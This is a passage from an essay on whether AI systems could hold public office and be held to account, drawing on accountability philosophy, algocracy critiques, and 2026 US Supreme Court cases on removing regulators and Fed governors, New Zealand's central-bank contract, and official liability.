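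Maximilian Kiener suggests that people could voluntarily close the responsibility gap. He compares taking responsibility to giving consent, where saying the right words changes what people owe one another. He rejects an earlier proposal that a military commander should agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon does. He proposes, more modestly, that a person can make herself answerable for harm, even after it has happened.

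The modest version is more plausible. Someone who volunteers to explain a failure and help put it right takes on a real duty, even though volunteering for another person's prison sentence would not make them guilty. Warsh did something similar in July, when he answered questions about inflation that had mostly occurred before he took office. But a volunteer can refuse, and officials are most likely to refuse after the worst failures. A government that relied on this idea would have to make answering for the AI system part of somebody's job and give that person enough information to answer well.

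Without that information and some control, she could become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she could do little to prevent, which protects the technology. Elish's cases include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the blame fell on the operators and pilots.

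Suppose a human officer must approve the AI regulator's orders, and 160 arrive in an eight-hour day, which gives her three minutes for each. After the wrongful closure, the minister can dismiss her, a court can hold her liable, her reputation suffers, and she can apologise on television. If an elected body had appointed her, she would have all five features. Yet almost nobody would say that her presence makes the system's power acceptable. The defence of human technocrats works only if the person with the five features also makes the decisions.

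### Whether a machine can be punished

Sparrow's objection to punishing a machine assumes that punishment must make its target worse off. On that assumption, switching off a system that has no interests would not punish it. There is no agreed test for whether an AI system has interests. If some systems do, governments would also have to consider whether it is wrong to give them decision-making jobs and delete them after mistakes.

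Deterrence does not require a capacity to suffer, so the sanction model could apply to any system that treats a likely penalty as a reason not to misbehave. Fines can change what companies do even though companies have no feelings, but the fines work through people who mind losing money.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argue that an artificial agent can be accountable without being responsible, and that people can censure it by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson object in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that such measures are no more a form of accountability than swatting a fly.

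Schmitz and Bryson base their objection on how AI systems respond to penalties, not on whether they are conscious. They argue that a bureaucracy needs people who respond reliably to penalties, and that human beings have a lasting aversion to losing their freedom, status or income. Engineers can easily design an AI system to respond to penalties, but they can just as easily remove that response. They could also delete its memory of earlier penalties, as could the system's operator or a hostile government that broke into it.

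People who want an AI to misbehave might be able to remove its aversion to penalties first, which is a good reason not to rely on that aversion alone. But penalties don't always influence humans either. A regulator who is about to retire on a secure pension, or who believes God wants the bank closed, may not care much about dismissal. Editing also threatens every desirable property of an AI system, including good aims. A law could forbid unauthorised changes, and inspectors could check for them.

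A different problem for the deterrence view is that a developer who can make a system fear penalties might simply train it to behave well, so the penalty seems unnecessary. One answer is that nobody can write down in advance everything a regulator should do, and penalties let a forum respond to conduct that nobody foresaw. Kun holds that sanctions are meant to steer future behaviour, and treats updating the AI system as a separate step after the sanction. A human official changes her behaviour because she dislikes the penalty, whereas engineers can change the machine directly and apply the same change to every copy.

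Updating an AI system will not deter a rival company's system, however, and it happens only after someone has noticed the harm. A large fine on the developer could work better on both counts, since other developers would see it and have a reason to look for similar faults in their own systems. This suggests that deterrence does not require punishing the machine, provided that the people who can change it have enough to lose.

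### Which part of the system would answer

Holding an AI system itself to account requires deciding what counts as the system. An AI model consists largely of weights, the numbers that its developer sets through training. An agency can run many copies of those weights at once. It also combines them with instructions, databases and other software, and the whole arrangement produces the decisions. Dismissing the system could therefore mean retiring the weights, shutting down one copy or replacing the whole arrangement.

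| If the officeholder is | Dismissing it means | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Withdrawing the model from every post | The agency's faulty instructions or data |
| A running copy | Stopping one copy | Identical copies that would make the same decision |
| The whole deployed system | Withdrawing the model, instructions and data from this post | The same weights working in another agency |

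Holding an AI to account gets harder as time passes. Suppose the system closes the bank in March, the developer replaces its weights in June, and parliament holds a hearing in September. The new model can read the old records and produce an explanation, but it did not make the decision. Punishing it may mean punishing the wrong thing, but if parliament does nothing, a developer could escape every hearing by releasing updates. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) identifies an accountability gap when an AI changes, or when the world changes around it. In the bank case, a rule that made sense in March could become harmful by September even if the weights stayed the same.

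Good records would solve part of this problem. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes using records of an AI agent's conduct, and certificates showing what authority a human has delegated to it, to work out which actions caused the harm after a failure. The agency would also need to keep the March weights so that investigators could rerun them. But the records would only identify the cause, and would not make the AI mind being punished.

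*The contractual vacuum* describes the same difficulty in administrative law. Under the law, a public decision-maker is supposed to have the record and the reasons, but outsourced AI spreads them across vendors, data systems and updates. The public authority remains formally responsible for facts it may not have. Courts have still reached judgements. The District Court of The Hague found that a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud violated the right to private life because the interference was not transparent or foreseeable enough, and it did not need to decide which part of the software counted as the decision-maker.

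The identity problem is therefore serious if the AI is the accountable party, but much less so if the agency is. Human institutions already work this way. Governors leave and committees change, but the central bank keeps its obligations and archives. Warsh could answer for his predecessors' decisions because he spoke for the same institution. The drawback is that no individual can explain from memory why a decision was made, since a deleted model cannot come back to testify as a former official can.

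### Whether opacity makes rule by AI illegitimate

Suppose a government solved these problems and always had someone to compensate victims. Danaher would still have a reason to object. His argument against "algocracy", a system in which algorithms structure public decisions, runs as follows:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to participate in decisions and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and understanding.
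3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse to show how this could happen. An algorithm gives each item whatever shelf space is free, so unrelated products sit side by side. Workers understand that this is meant to save space, but they cannot find anything without the algorithm's directions. Public officials could likewise adopt one useful decision-making system after another until nobody could follow how they worked together.

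Danaher thinks citizens must be able to scrutinise the factors a decision-making system uses, though not every technical detail. He would not be satisfied if they were told only that the system is good at catching tax evaders. Trade secrets, machine learning and the interaction of many programs make this scrutiny difficult. He does not conclude that governments should simply abandon such systems, since they can bring large benefits, including fairer procedures.

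*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* replies that people may overestimate how opaque AI systems are. Many systems use simple methods that people can read, such as decision trees, and researchers have ways of explaining particular outputs of complex ones. This is more reassuring about a program that calculates benefits than about a general-purpose AI system running a central bank, which would probably be complex.

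A bigger difficulty is that Danaher's standard seems to condemn human experts too. Few voters can scrutinise the Fed's economic models, and an experienced judge may know more than she can put into words. Danaher accepts that expert rule has this problem and thinks algorithms may make it worse. But a defender of central banks could say it is enough if a forum with expert help understands a decision on the public's behalf. If so, an AI officeholder would need to be intelligible to such a forum, but not to ordinary citizens. Danaher's argument would then be a reason to reject only those systems that nobody can understand.

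Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to the public. A secretive minister, for instance, may break her duty to justify a decision. An algorithm does not seem to have such duties, so its opacity cannot be wrong for the same reason. Volkov concludes that standards made for human rulers apply less forcefully to algorithms, and that critics need new grounds for calling rule by algorithm illegitimate.

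He concludes only that one argument fails, which is not a defence of rule by AI. The argument may also survive, because the duties could belong to the people behind the algorithm. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt 2024) treats legitimacy as a relation between the people who wield power through an automated system, including its developers and the officials who use it, and the people subject to it. For example, when courts adopted COMPAS for decisions about detention before trial, its developer, Northpointe, gained influence over a power that had belonged to the state. Under this approach, parliament and the developer would owe the bank's employees an explanation even if the AI regulator owed them nothing.

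Volkov could reply that a sufficiently autonomous system leaves no human wielding the power. But people decided to install it and decide each day to leave it running. His reply would hold fully only if nobody could stop the system, and citizens would then live under a ruler that owed them nothing, which sounds like a new reason to call it illegitimate.

Stone and Mittelstadt also argue that accuracy or expertise gives no one a right to power, which is close to the premise that unelected power needs more than good results. They consider three better justifications. Consent often fails because people have little choice about being subject to an automated system and cannot see how it works. Public reason, which roughly means justifying power by reasons that citizens can share, answers only some of the questions. They are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation. On their view, a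 parliamentary vote to create an AI regulator would have some moral weight of its own, in addition to any help it gave in selecting a good system.

### Sætra's defence of an AI technocracy

Sætra approaches the question through a thought experiment. A society finds a "magical decision box" that accepts goals and limits and returns policies. Rigorous tests show that it does much better than human experts, and nobody has found a major error. Nobody can work out how it reasons either. His principle that society should adopt the best policies therefore favours using the box. He then considers five objections:

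- **People need politics.** Sætra replies that citizens of large modern states already take little part in policymaking. They could spend more of their time debating society's values.
- **Government without participation is illegitimate.** He would let citizens set the goals and help design the algorithms.
- **Machines are not moral.** He notes that a ban on computers making decisions that affect people's wellbeing would rule out even automatic brakes.
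- **The machine is not transparent.** Politicians do not fully understand their experts either, he replies, and can judge policies by their results.
- **Nobody is clearly accountable.** The producers, or a human council that supervises the machine, could take responsibility.

Sætra's comparisons with existing governments are fair, and they stop critics from measuring AI against an ideal democracy. Some of his replies are weaker. Automatic brakes affect people's wellbeing but have no authority over anyone, so a critic could accept them and still object to AI officeholders. Sætra also argues that a system is transparent if nothing about it is secret, but publishing every weight in a model might not help a parliamentary committee understand why the model closed a bank.

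Judging decision-makers by results works best when results come quickly. Inflation depends on wars, harvests and luck as well as interest rates, and the effects of a decision can take a long time to appear. Maskin and Tirole favour insulated officials partly because feedback is sometimes slow. In posts where feedback is slow, the public has the least evidence that a black-box AI is working.

Sætra's answer on accountability matters most for the comparison with technocrats, but it has an internal problem. He says politicians could not be responsible for an AI technocracy as they are for a bureaucracy, because they would not control it. He then gives responsibility to a council, but the council would have no more control than the politicians unless its members had expertise, time, and the power to stop or overrule the system. The backup and control mechanisms he asks for would supply some of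 that power, but the more often the council used it, the closer the system would come to being an adviser rather than a decision-maker.

The box also has no maker, which removes one of the main worries about real AI. Sætra acknowledges that companies build AI systems, often for profit, and that giving a system power also gives power to its creators. He therefore wants much stronger supervision for a real system than for a magical one. His defence shows that a well-supervised AI technocracy might be acceptable, but it leaves open whether anyone could supervise one well enough.

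### Keeping all responsibility with humans

Schmitz and Bryson would not let an AI system hold responsibility at all. They warn about "ethics sinks", arrangements in which people wrongly treat a machine as the responsible party, so that the responsibility disappears. These are not inevitable, in their view, because people choose how to design systems and agencies. They give governments three rules:

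1. Keep clear and just lines of human accountability for any decision that involves AI.
2. Make sure that humans can verify that the system is working correctly.
3. Use AI only where it does not weaken a bureaucracy's legitimacy or its long-term care of public institutions.

The first rule also protects people from becoming moral crumple zones, meaning people who are blamed for the failures of automated systems they had little control over. Anyone who answers for a decision must have discretion over it and must dislike punishment. The officer with three minutes per file dislikes punishment but has no real discretion, while an AI officeholder would have discretion but no dependable aversion to penalties.

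Schmitz and Bryson describe a bargain in which civil servants give up some of their freedom to act on their own views and, in return, carry little blame for decisions that follow the rules. Elected politicians take the responsibility, which they call a useful fiction. If bureaucracies can move blame from the clerk who made a decision to a minister who never saw it, they might also be able to move blame for a machine's decision to a minister.

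The framework has the most trouble with its second rule. Schmitz and Bryson argue that people can check a system's outputs without understanding how it works inside. For instance, a person can read two documents and check whether an AI system has correctly marked the points on which the documents disagree. They claim that such checks will always be possible as long as humans can read laws and policy outcomes. But a person can read a decision without being able to tell whether it is right. Economists may argue for years about whether a clearly stated decision, such as raising the interest rate by a quarter of a point, was a mistake.

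Applied strictly, the rule would exclude AI from many of the posts that societies give to technocrats, because correct answers in those posts are often hard to recognise. Human officials would fail the same test. A looser reading allows more than Schmitz and Bryson seem to want. They accept verification within a range of certainty fixed in advance, so a minister could answer for a system that issues routine licences with a known error rate, even if nobody approved each licence. That system would be a minor AI officeholder, because its decisions would take effect without human acceptance. Schmitz and Bryson would still not let AI set goals or choose between contested policies.

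The argument for their third rule does not depend on blame. Civil servants have different moral views, and some of them question bad instructions or report wrongdoing. Replacing many of them with one company's system would remove much of that variety. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) similarly treats disagreement among officials as a protection against tyranny. A government with bad intentions would have to persuade thousands of officials to carry out its orders, but with a single AI system it might need to change only one set of instructions.

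This argument is strongest against using AI throughout a bureaucracy, since a single AI system on a committee of twelve would leave eleven people to object. The argument also depends on how often human officials resist, and some bureaucracies have carried out terrible orders efficiently. Even so, having a minister answer for each AI system would not remove the danger, because the minister might be the person giving the orders.

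## Legal and historical records of how human officials are appointed and removed

Critics of AI officeholders compare them with human officials who can be removed and whose authority comes from elected bodies. Most US regulators came to fit that description much better on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided two cases about dismissal. The Court let presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies for any reason, but kept a governor of the Federal Reserve in her job.

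### Dismissing a regulator

The Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and by law a president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any of the three legal grounds for dismissal. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which followed *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the commissioners' protection from dismissal.

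In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six justices against three overruled *Humphrey's Executor* and upheld the dismissal. Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion argues roughly as follows:

1. The Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must see that officials carry out the laws faithfully.
2. No president can do this alone, so other officers exercise the president's power on the president's behalf.
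3. A president who cannot dismiss those officers cannot answer to the public for what they do.
4. FTC commissioners exercise executive power, because they write binding rules, judge cases and sue companies.
5. The president must therefore be able to dismiss them at will.

Roberts relies heavily on a 1789 debate in the first Congress about who could dismiss the heads of new government departments. James Madison argued that the president's power to remove officers preserved a "chain of dependence", in which officers depend on the president and the president on the community. Roberts also cites Alexander Hamilton's warning that when several people share executive power, the public cannot tell whom to blame. In 1935 the Court had avoided this reasoning by describing the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts replies that an agency that enforces some 80 laws and won a $2.5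 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025 plainly exercises executive power.

On this view, the purpose of removal is to keep officers in line with the president, who answers to voters and takes the blame. Removal therefore does not have to be a penalty for bad work, and Slaughter could have lost her job even if she had been an excellent commissioner.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that in 1789 the House debated only whether the president had a power of removal, not whether Congress could limit it. Dozens of agencies had since operated under commissioners or board members whom presidents could dismiss only for cause, and she thought this long practice deserved significant weight. Congress had considered independence essential when it created those agencies, and citizens and companies had come to rely on it. Roberts answered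 that if removal is part of the executive power, Congress cannot limit it. If Congress needed only a reasonable ground for protecting officials, he added, it could take the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department out of the president's control.

Roberts also doubts that protected officials are as independent as their defenders believe. He writes that freedom from the president "does not deliver us to a promised land of technocratic governance". He quotes an article in which Kagan, then a law professor, argued that insulating officials from the president tends to increase Congress's influence over them.

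The majority's argument is weakest where it relies on voters to hold the president accountable. Voters judge a president on wars, taxes and prices together, and few will change their vote over a dismissal at the FTC. The Constitution also bars a second-term president from running again, so voters can punish only the president's party. But under the old law, voters who disliked the FTC's decisions had even less influence. They had to wait for commissioners' terms to end or persuade Congress to change the agency's powers.

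The ruling makes one of the five features easier to find in both human regulators and machines. If accountability means that the president can remove a regulator at will, a president who could switch off an AI regulator at any time would have all the control that Roberts requires. The AI might lack the independent judgment to refuse an improper order, but a human regulator who refuses one can now lose her job for it.

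Many other regulators now face the same risk. Trump has also fired Democratic members of agencies that protect workers from discrimination and consumers from unsafe products, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The ruling does not extend to ordinary civil servants, but the law firm Jones Day, in *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026), expects lawyers to argue that it should.

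### Dismissing a central banker

The seven governors of the Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". Lisa Cook's term runs until 2038, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). In August 2025 Trump announced her removal over allegations of mortgage fraud. A senior housing official had accused her of declaring two homes, in Michigan and Georgia, as her primary residence in 2021, before she joined the Fed. Borrowers can get cheaper loans on a primary residence. Cook denied the allegation and sued.

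In *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to leave Fed governor Lisa Cook in office while her lawsuit continues. The majority held that the for-cause protection for Fed governors is constitutional and that a president must give a governor notice and a chance to respond before dismissing her, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that Cook could not properly dispute the charges without those steps. Accepting the government's position would "transform the Federal Reserve's for-cause protection into at-will employment" (quoted in CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*, 2026), because a president could remove a governor just by finding an accusation against her.

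The Court distinguished the Fed from the FTC on historical grounds. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced the money supply, never came under full presidential control, and the Court treats the Fed's power over monetary policy as part of the same tradition. This reason is narrower than the economists' case for insulation, which would also cover some regulators. It also covers only part of the Fed's work, because the Fed writes rules for banks and supervises them, much as the FTC does with other companies. Jones Day reports that both concurring and dissenting justices asked how much executive power the Fed may exercise while its governors keep their protection from removal.

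Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Barrett dissented in Cook's case, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump mounts new bid to oust Fed Governor Lisa Cook*. All four had voted to let Trump dismiss Slaughter, while the three liberal justices had sided with both women. Only Roberts and Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases, so the distinction between a regulator and a central banker currently depends on their two votes.

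The Court did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong or whether the allegations would count as cause. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump moves ahead with effort to fire Fed governor* (2026), Roberts added in a footnote that nothing prevented Trump from "trying again" with proper notice. On 5 August the White House wrote to Cook that the president was considering removing her, and gave her three weeks to answer. The White House argued in the letter that a governor's job requires basic trustworthiness in financial matters.

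Lisa Cook's lawyer replied that the error was an oversight on a form supplied by her lender, and that the lender knew about her other home. CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook pushes back on Trump firing threat* reports that he also said nobody had accused her of receiving a better interest rate as a result. He argued, too, that the alleged mistake happened in her private life before she took office. Governors will be even harder to remove if that defence succeeds, but if it fails, a future president could search a governor's whole life for a cause to remove them.

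In October Trump set up a committee to investigate Cook and hold a closed four-hour hearing at the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry*. Its members are Kevin Hassett, his top economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom he appointed to lead the federal agency against workplace discrimination; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for Labor Secretary. The committee must report its findings and recommend whether there is cause to remove her. The White House postponed the hearing from early November to 14 December 2026.

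On 17 November Cook's lawyers released a letter declining to attend. They called the committee a "façade" for a decision Trump had already made, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The administration had warned that the committee might hold her absence against her.

The hearing has the outward features of accountability as Bovens defines it. But the president chose the forum and has wanted to remove her for more than a year, partly, she argues, because she would not vote for lower interest rates. His motives determine whether the hearing holds her to account for a mortgage form or for her votes, and those motives cannot be determined from the hearing's rules.

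Cook's case also shows how slow for-cause removal can be. Fifteen months after Trump first tried to dismiss her, she was still voting on interest rates. No earlier president had tried to remove a Fed governor since the Fed was created in 1913. The easiest way for a president to change the Fed's leadership is to wait for a term to end. Jerome Powell's term as chair ended in May 2026, and Trump replaced him with Warsh without having to prove cause.

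### New Zealand's contract with its governor

New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 gave the central bank one main job, keeping prices stable, and made one person, the governor, responsible for it. The governor and the finance minister had to sign a public agreement that set an inflation target. The bank's board monitored the governor's performance, and the minister could have the governor dismissed if it was inadequate. The government could override the target, but it had to do so openly.

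The act specified a goal, a forum and a penalty, which the American rules leave vague. A Fed governor can lose her job over misconduct, but the law does not define missing an inflation target as cause for removal.

The economist Carl Walsh worked out what an ideal penalty would look like in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995). The problem he addresses is a central bank that wants low inflation but also wants to push output above the level the economy can sustain. In a simple version of the model, the bank tries to minimise:

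½π² + ½λ(*y* − *k*)²

π is inflation relative to the rate the public wants, and *y* is output relative to its sustainable level. The bank wants output to be *k* above that level, and λ is the weight it gives to this goal. Output depends on surprise inflation and shocks, so *y* = π − πᵉ + *e*, where πᵉ is the inflation people expect and *e* is a shock such as a jump in oil prices.

People understand the bank's temptation and come to expect higher inflation. The bank then gains no extra output on average, but inflation settles at λ*k*. If λ is 0.5 and *k* is 4, average inflation is 2 points too high. Walsh's solution is a penalty on the central banker proportional to inflation. With a penalty of λ*k*, or 2 units, for each point of inflation, the results are:

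| Shock to output | Inflation without the penalty | Inflation with the penalty | Output in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| +3 | 1 | −1 | +2 |

Inflation is 2 points lower in every row, and output is the same. Because each additional point of inflation carries the same penalty, the banker still lets inflation rise after a bad shock, which protects jobs. A rule that dismissed her whenever inflation passed a fixed limit would give her little extra reason to reduce inflation well below the limit, and near it she might cut output sharply to save her job. New Zealand's agreements reduced this problem by allowing for some shocks outside the bank's control, such as changes in indirect taxes.

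Bennett McCallum objected the same year, in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence*, that the contract moves the problem from the bank to the minister. Someone has to impose the penalty, and a government that is itself tempted by inflation has little reason to punish a governor for producing it.

The first test came when inflation rose slightly above the 0 to 2 percent target range in 1995, and again in 1996. The governor, Don Brash, had to explain the breach. The board reviewed his performance and did not recommend dismissal, and the minister kept him. After the 1996 election, a new agreement widened the range to 0 to 3 percent. Brash stayed until 2002, when he resigned to run for parliament.

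McCallum could take this as support, since the politicians loosened the target instead of enforcing the penalty. But the misses were only a few tenths of a point, so dismissing Brash would have been harsh, and the narrow range may have been too hard to hit. The act did require him to account for a specific failure in public, which most central bankers did not have to do at the time.

New Zealand missed its inflation target by much more after it had given interest-rate decisions to a committee. By 2022 inflation had passed 7 percent, against a target range of 1 to 3 percent. That November the government still appointed the governor, Adrian Orr, to a second five-year term. He resigned in March 2025, by which time inflation was back within the range, and the bank later said that he had disagreed with the government over the bank's funding. Much of the inflation came from the pandemic and the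 war in Ukraine, so keeping Orr may have been fair, but the same uncertainty about causes would let a minister excuse almost any governor.

### How often officials lose their posts

Worldwide, central bank governors lose their jobs more often than the American and New Zealand cases suggest. Economists measure this with the turnover rate, the average number of governor changes per year. A country with five changes in 20 years has a rate of 0.25, or one change every four years, about as often as many countries hold elections. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), treated frequent changes in developing countries as a sign that the bank was not independent, whatever its legal status.

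Dreher, Sturm and de Haan questioned that reading in *Does high inflation cause central bankers to lose their job?* (2008). They collected the terms of central bank governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and estimated the chance that a country would replace its governor in a given year. That chance rose with inflation, with political instability, around elections, and as more of the governor's term passed. Frequent changes could therefore be a result of bad performance as well as a cause of it. Once they allowed for this, turnover no longer helped to explain differences in average inflation between countries.

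The link with inflation supports the case for technocrats, because it suggests that governors lose their jobs over poor results. The link with elections offers less support, since an election is not evidence of how well a governor has done. It is also impossible to tell from the data whether a minister fired a governor for failing or for refusing to print money, because both kinds of dismissal would happen when inflation is high.

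Federal judges in the United States are far more secure. They hold their posts for life unless the House of Representatives impeaches them and two thirds of the Senate votes to convict. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, the House impeached 15 judges between 1789 and 2025, and the Senate removed eight. Roughly 4,000 people have held these posts, so the Senate has removed about one in 500.

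A criminal conviction is not enough to remove a US federal judge. Harry Claiborne went to prison for tax offences in 1986 and kept drawing his salary until the Senate removed him later that year. The Senate has almost never removed a judge for decisions made on the bench. In 1805 it acquitted Justice Samuel Chase, whose opponents objected to the partisan way he had conducted trials, and later Congresses have generally taken the acquittal as a warning against removing judges for their rulings. A litigant who loses because of a judge's mistake can appeal, and the higher court may overturn the decision, but the judge keeps her post.

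For judges, then, removability mainly protects against crime and corruption. The public has almost no way to remove a judge who is honest but often wrong. Defenders of judicial independence think that is a strength, and they are probably right, but they cannot then object that the public could not dismiss an AI judge for bad rulings. They would have to rely on other differences, such as an AI's inability to give reasons that it understands and stands by.

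The count of eight removals understates the pressure on judges, because some resign when an investigation begins, and three of the 15 impeached judges left before the Senate reached a verdict. The turnover data for governors have a similar problem, since a forced resignation can look like an ordinary one when the governor agrees to leave quietly.

### The chain from voters to officials

Appointment is meant to give unelected officials a share of the voters' authority. Voters elect the president, the president nominates Fed governors, and the Senate confirms them, but the connection can be weak at each step.

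Hardly any voters choose a president with the Fed's board in mind. The Electoral College can also give the office to a candidate who lost the popular vote, as it did in 2000 and 2016. Every state has two senators, so a voter in Wyoming has more than 60 times as much influence over a confirmation vote as a voter in California.

Long terms further weaken the link between voters and governors. Joe Biden, elected in 2020, appointed Cook in 2022 and reappointed her in 2023 to a term ending in 2038. Anyone under 35 when that term ends will have been too young to vote in the 2020 election. A voter who wanted a different policy would have to wait for later presidents to fill other seats. With seven seats and 14-year terms, one term ends every two years, so a president would normally fill two seats in four years and need two full terms to appoint a majority, unless governors leave early.

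Dismissing Fed governor Lisa Cook would speed up turnover on the board, and replacing her would give Trump's appointees a majority, according to Boston 25 News' *Fed governor Lisa Cook slams Trump's renewed threat to fire her* (2026). Someone who thinks a central bank should follow the latest election could call this a democratic correction, while someone who thinks staggered terms exist to prevent sudden changes would call it an attack on the board's design.

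Five of the twelve votes on interest rates are even further from the public. They belong to presidents of the regional Federal Reserve Banks, whom neither the US president nor the Senate chooses. Each regional bank's directors, some of them elected by private banks, select its president, subject to the approval of the Fed's board in Washington. The chain of accountability still exists, because Congress wrote the law that created this arrangement. Regional bank presidents cast five of the votes when the committee voted 12–0 to raise rates in September 2026.

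If a parliament voted directly to install an AI central banker, the chain would be shorter than that, but legislators would still need some way to judge the system's aims.

### Whether the threat of removal changes conduct

Dismissals may be rare because officials fear dismissal and behave well, or because dismissal is almost impossible and officials know they can ignore the threat. The record of eight judges and no Fed governors removed fits either explanation.

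Cook's votes are a rare record of how an official acts under threat of removal. Until October 2026 she had always voted with the majority on the Fed's rate-setting committee. On 28 October, with the White House hearing pending, the committee voted 10–2 to leave rates unchanged. Cook and Beth Hammack, who heads the Cleveland Fed, wanted to raise them immediately, according to *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook* (2026), a report on a German investor site. In November Cook called for more increases. Trump wanted lower rates, so the threat evidently did not make her obey him.

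The case may still have affected her votes. A governor accused of being open to pressure might try to disprove it by voting for a higher rate than she otherwise would, though inflation may simply have convinced her that a higher rate was needed. Her case is also weak evidence about her colleagues, who have watched a governor spend more than a year defending herself and might prefer to avoid the same. If one of them kept quiet for that reason, the voting record would not show it.

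New Zealand's experience is just as hard to interpret. Inflation was much lower in the 1990s than in the 1980s, but it had begun to fall before the act took effect in 1990, and it also fell in many countries without such a contract. Brash might have fought inflation equally hard without the threat of dismissal. He had been governor since 1988, and a government that wanted low inflation would probably have chosen someone who shared its aim. Selection and the threat of dismissal would then both have contributed to the fall in inflation, in unknown proportions.

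Better evidence comes from officials who face the threat of removal at regular intervals. Huber and Gordon, in *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), studied 22,095 criminal cases in Pennsylvania, where trial judges must periodically win voters' approval to stay in office. Sentences grew longer as a judge's next election approached, and Huber and Gordon attributed at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of prison time to this effect. Since the same judges were doing the same job throughout, differences in character are an unlikely explanation.

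The study shows that the risk of losing a post can change how officials use power. It cannot show how a Fed governor would react to a president, because these judges answer to voters, unlike the technocrats in this comparison. The change may not always be for the better, since a defendant's crime is no worse in an election year. Huber and Gordon argue that voters notice a sentence that seems too light more readily than one that is too harsh, so judges protect themselves by being severe.

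The *Slaughter* ruling may eventually provide a similar test for regulators. The FTC's powers stayed the same while its commissioners lost their protection, so researchers could compare its decisions before and after. However, they would have trouble separating the effect of fear of dismissal from the effect of a change in personnel, because Trump had removed the Democratic commissioners more than a year before the Court ruled.

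## Public inquiries into two automated government schemes and who was held liable

Personal liability would matter most for officials who are hard to dismiss, such as judges, because a court could still order them to pay damages. In practice, the law also shields many of these officials from lawsuits. In the two best-known cases where computer-assisted government decisions harmed benefit claimants, in Australia and the Netherlands, the state paid compensation and individual officials paid almost nothing.

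### What the law exposes officials to

In the United States, people cannot sue a judge for damages over a judicial decision, even one made in bad faith, though a judge can still go to prison for taking a bribe. The Supreme Court applied this immunity strictly in *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978). An Indiana judge had approved, without a hearing, a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. The girl believed that surgeons were removing her appendix, and learned the truth after she married and could not become pregnant. The Court ruled that the judge was immune because approving a petition was a judicial act and no law clearly put this one outside his court's powers.

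Qualified immunity protects most other American officials when people sue them for violating constitutional rights. Under *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982), an official owes no damages unless she violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time, and courts often look for an earlier case with very similar facts. In 2019 a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by two businessmen who accused police officers in Fresno, California, of stealing more than $225,000 during a search. The judges agreed that theft was morally wrong but found that no earlier decision had clearly established that stealing property seized under a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures. Since 2009, courts have been free to dismiss a case on this ground without deciding whether the conduct was unconstitutional, so officials who later do the same thing may also be immune.

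Officials who lose in court seldom pay the damages themselves. *Police Indemnification* (2014), by the law professor Joanna Schwartz, examined records from dozens of American police forces and found that governments paid 99.98 percent of the money people won in civil rights cases against officers between 2006 and 2011.

In England, Australia and other common-law countries, a person can sue an official for misfeasance in public office, which roughly means deliberate abuse of power. The claimant must prove four things:

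1. The official was using, or deliberately failing to use, a public power.
2. She meant to harm the claimant, or she knew that she was acting unlawfully.
3. If she did not mean to cause harm, she knew that her conduct would probably cause it.
4. The harm followed from what she did.

A misfeasance claim can rest on reckless indifference instead of knowledge, but even serious carelessness is not enough. This standard proved hard to meet when the creditors of BCCI, a bank that collapsed in 1991 after a huge fraud, sued the Bank of England for supervising it badly. Parliament had barred lawsuits over that supervision unless the Bank had acted in bad faith, so the creditors had to allege misfeasance. The trial opened in January 2004, and the creditors' side abandoned the case in November 2005 without a finding against any official.

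Claims of misfeasance occasionally succeed. Morton (2026), in *Misfeasance case paves way for robodebt action*, reported an "extraordinary and rare" judgment against a former director of the watchdog for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Legal experts said the judgment could help people sue other public servants who knowingly or recklessly abused their power.

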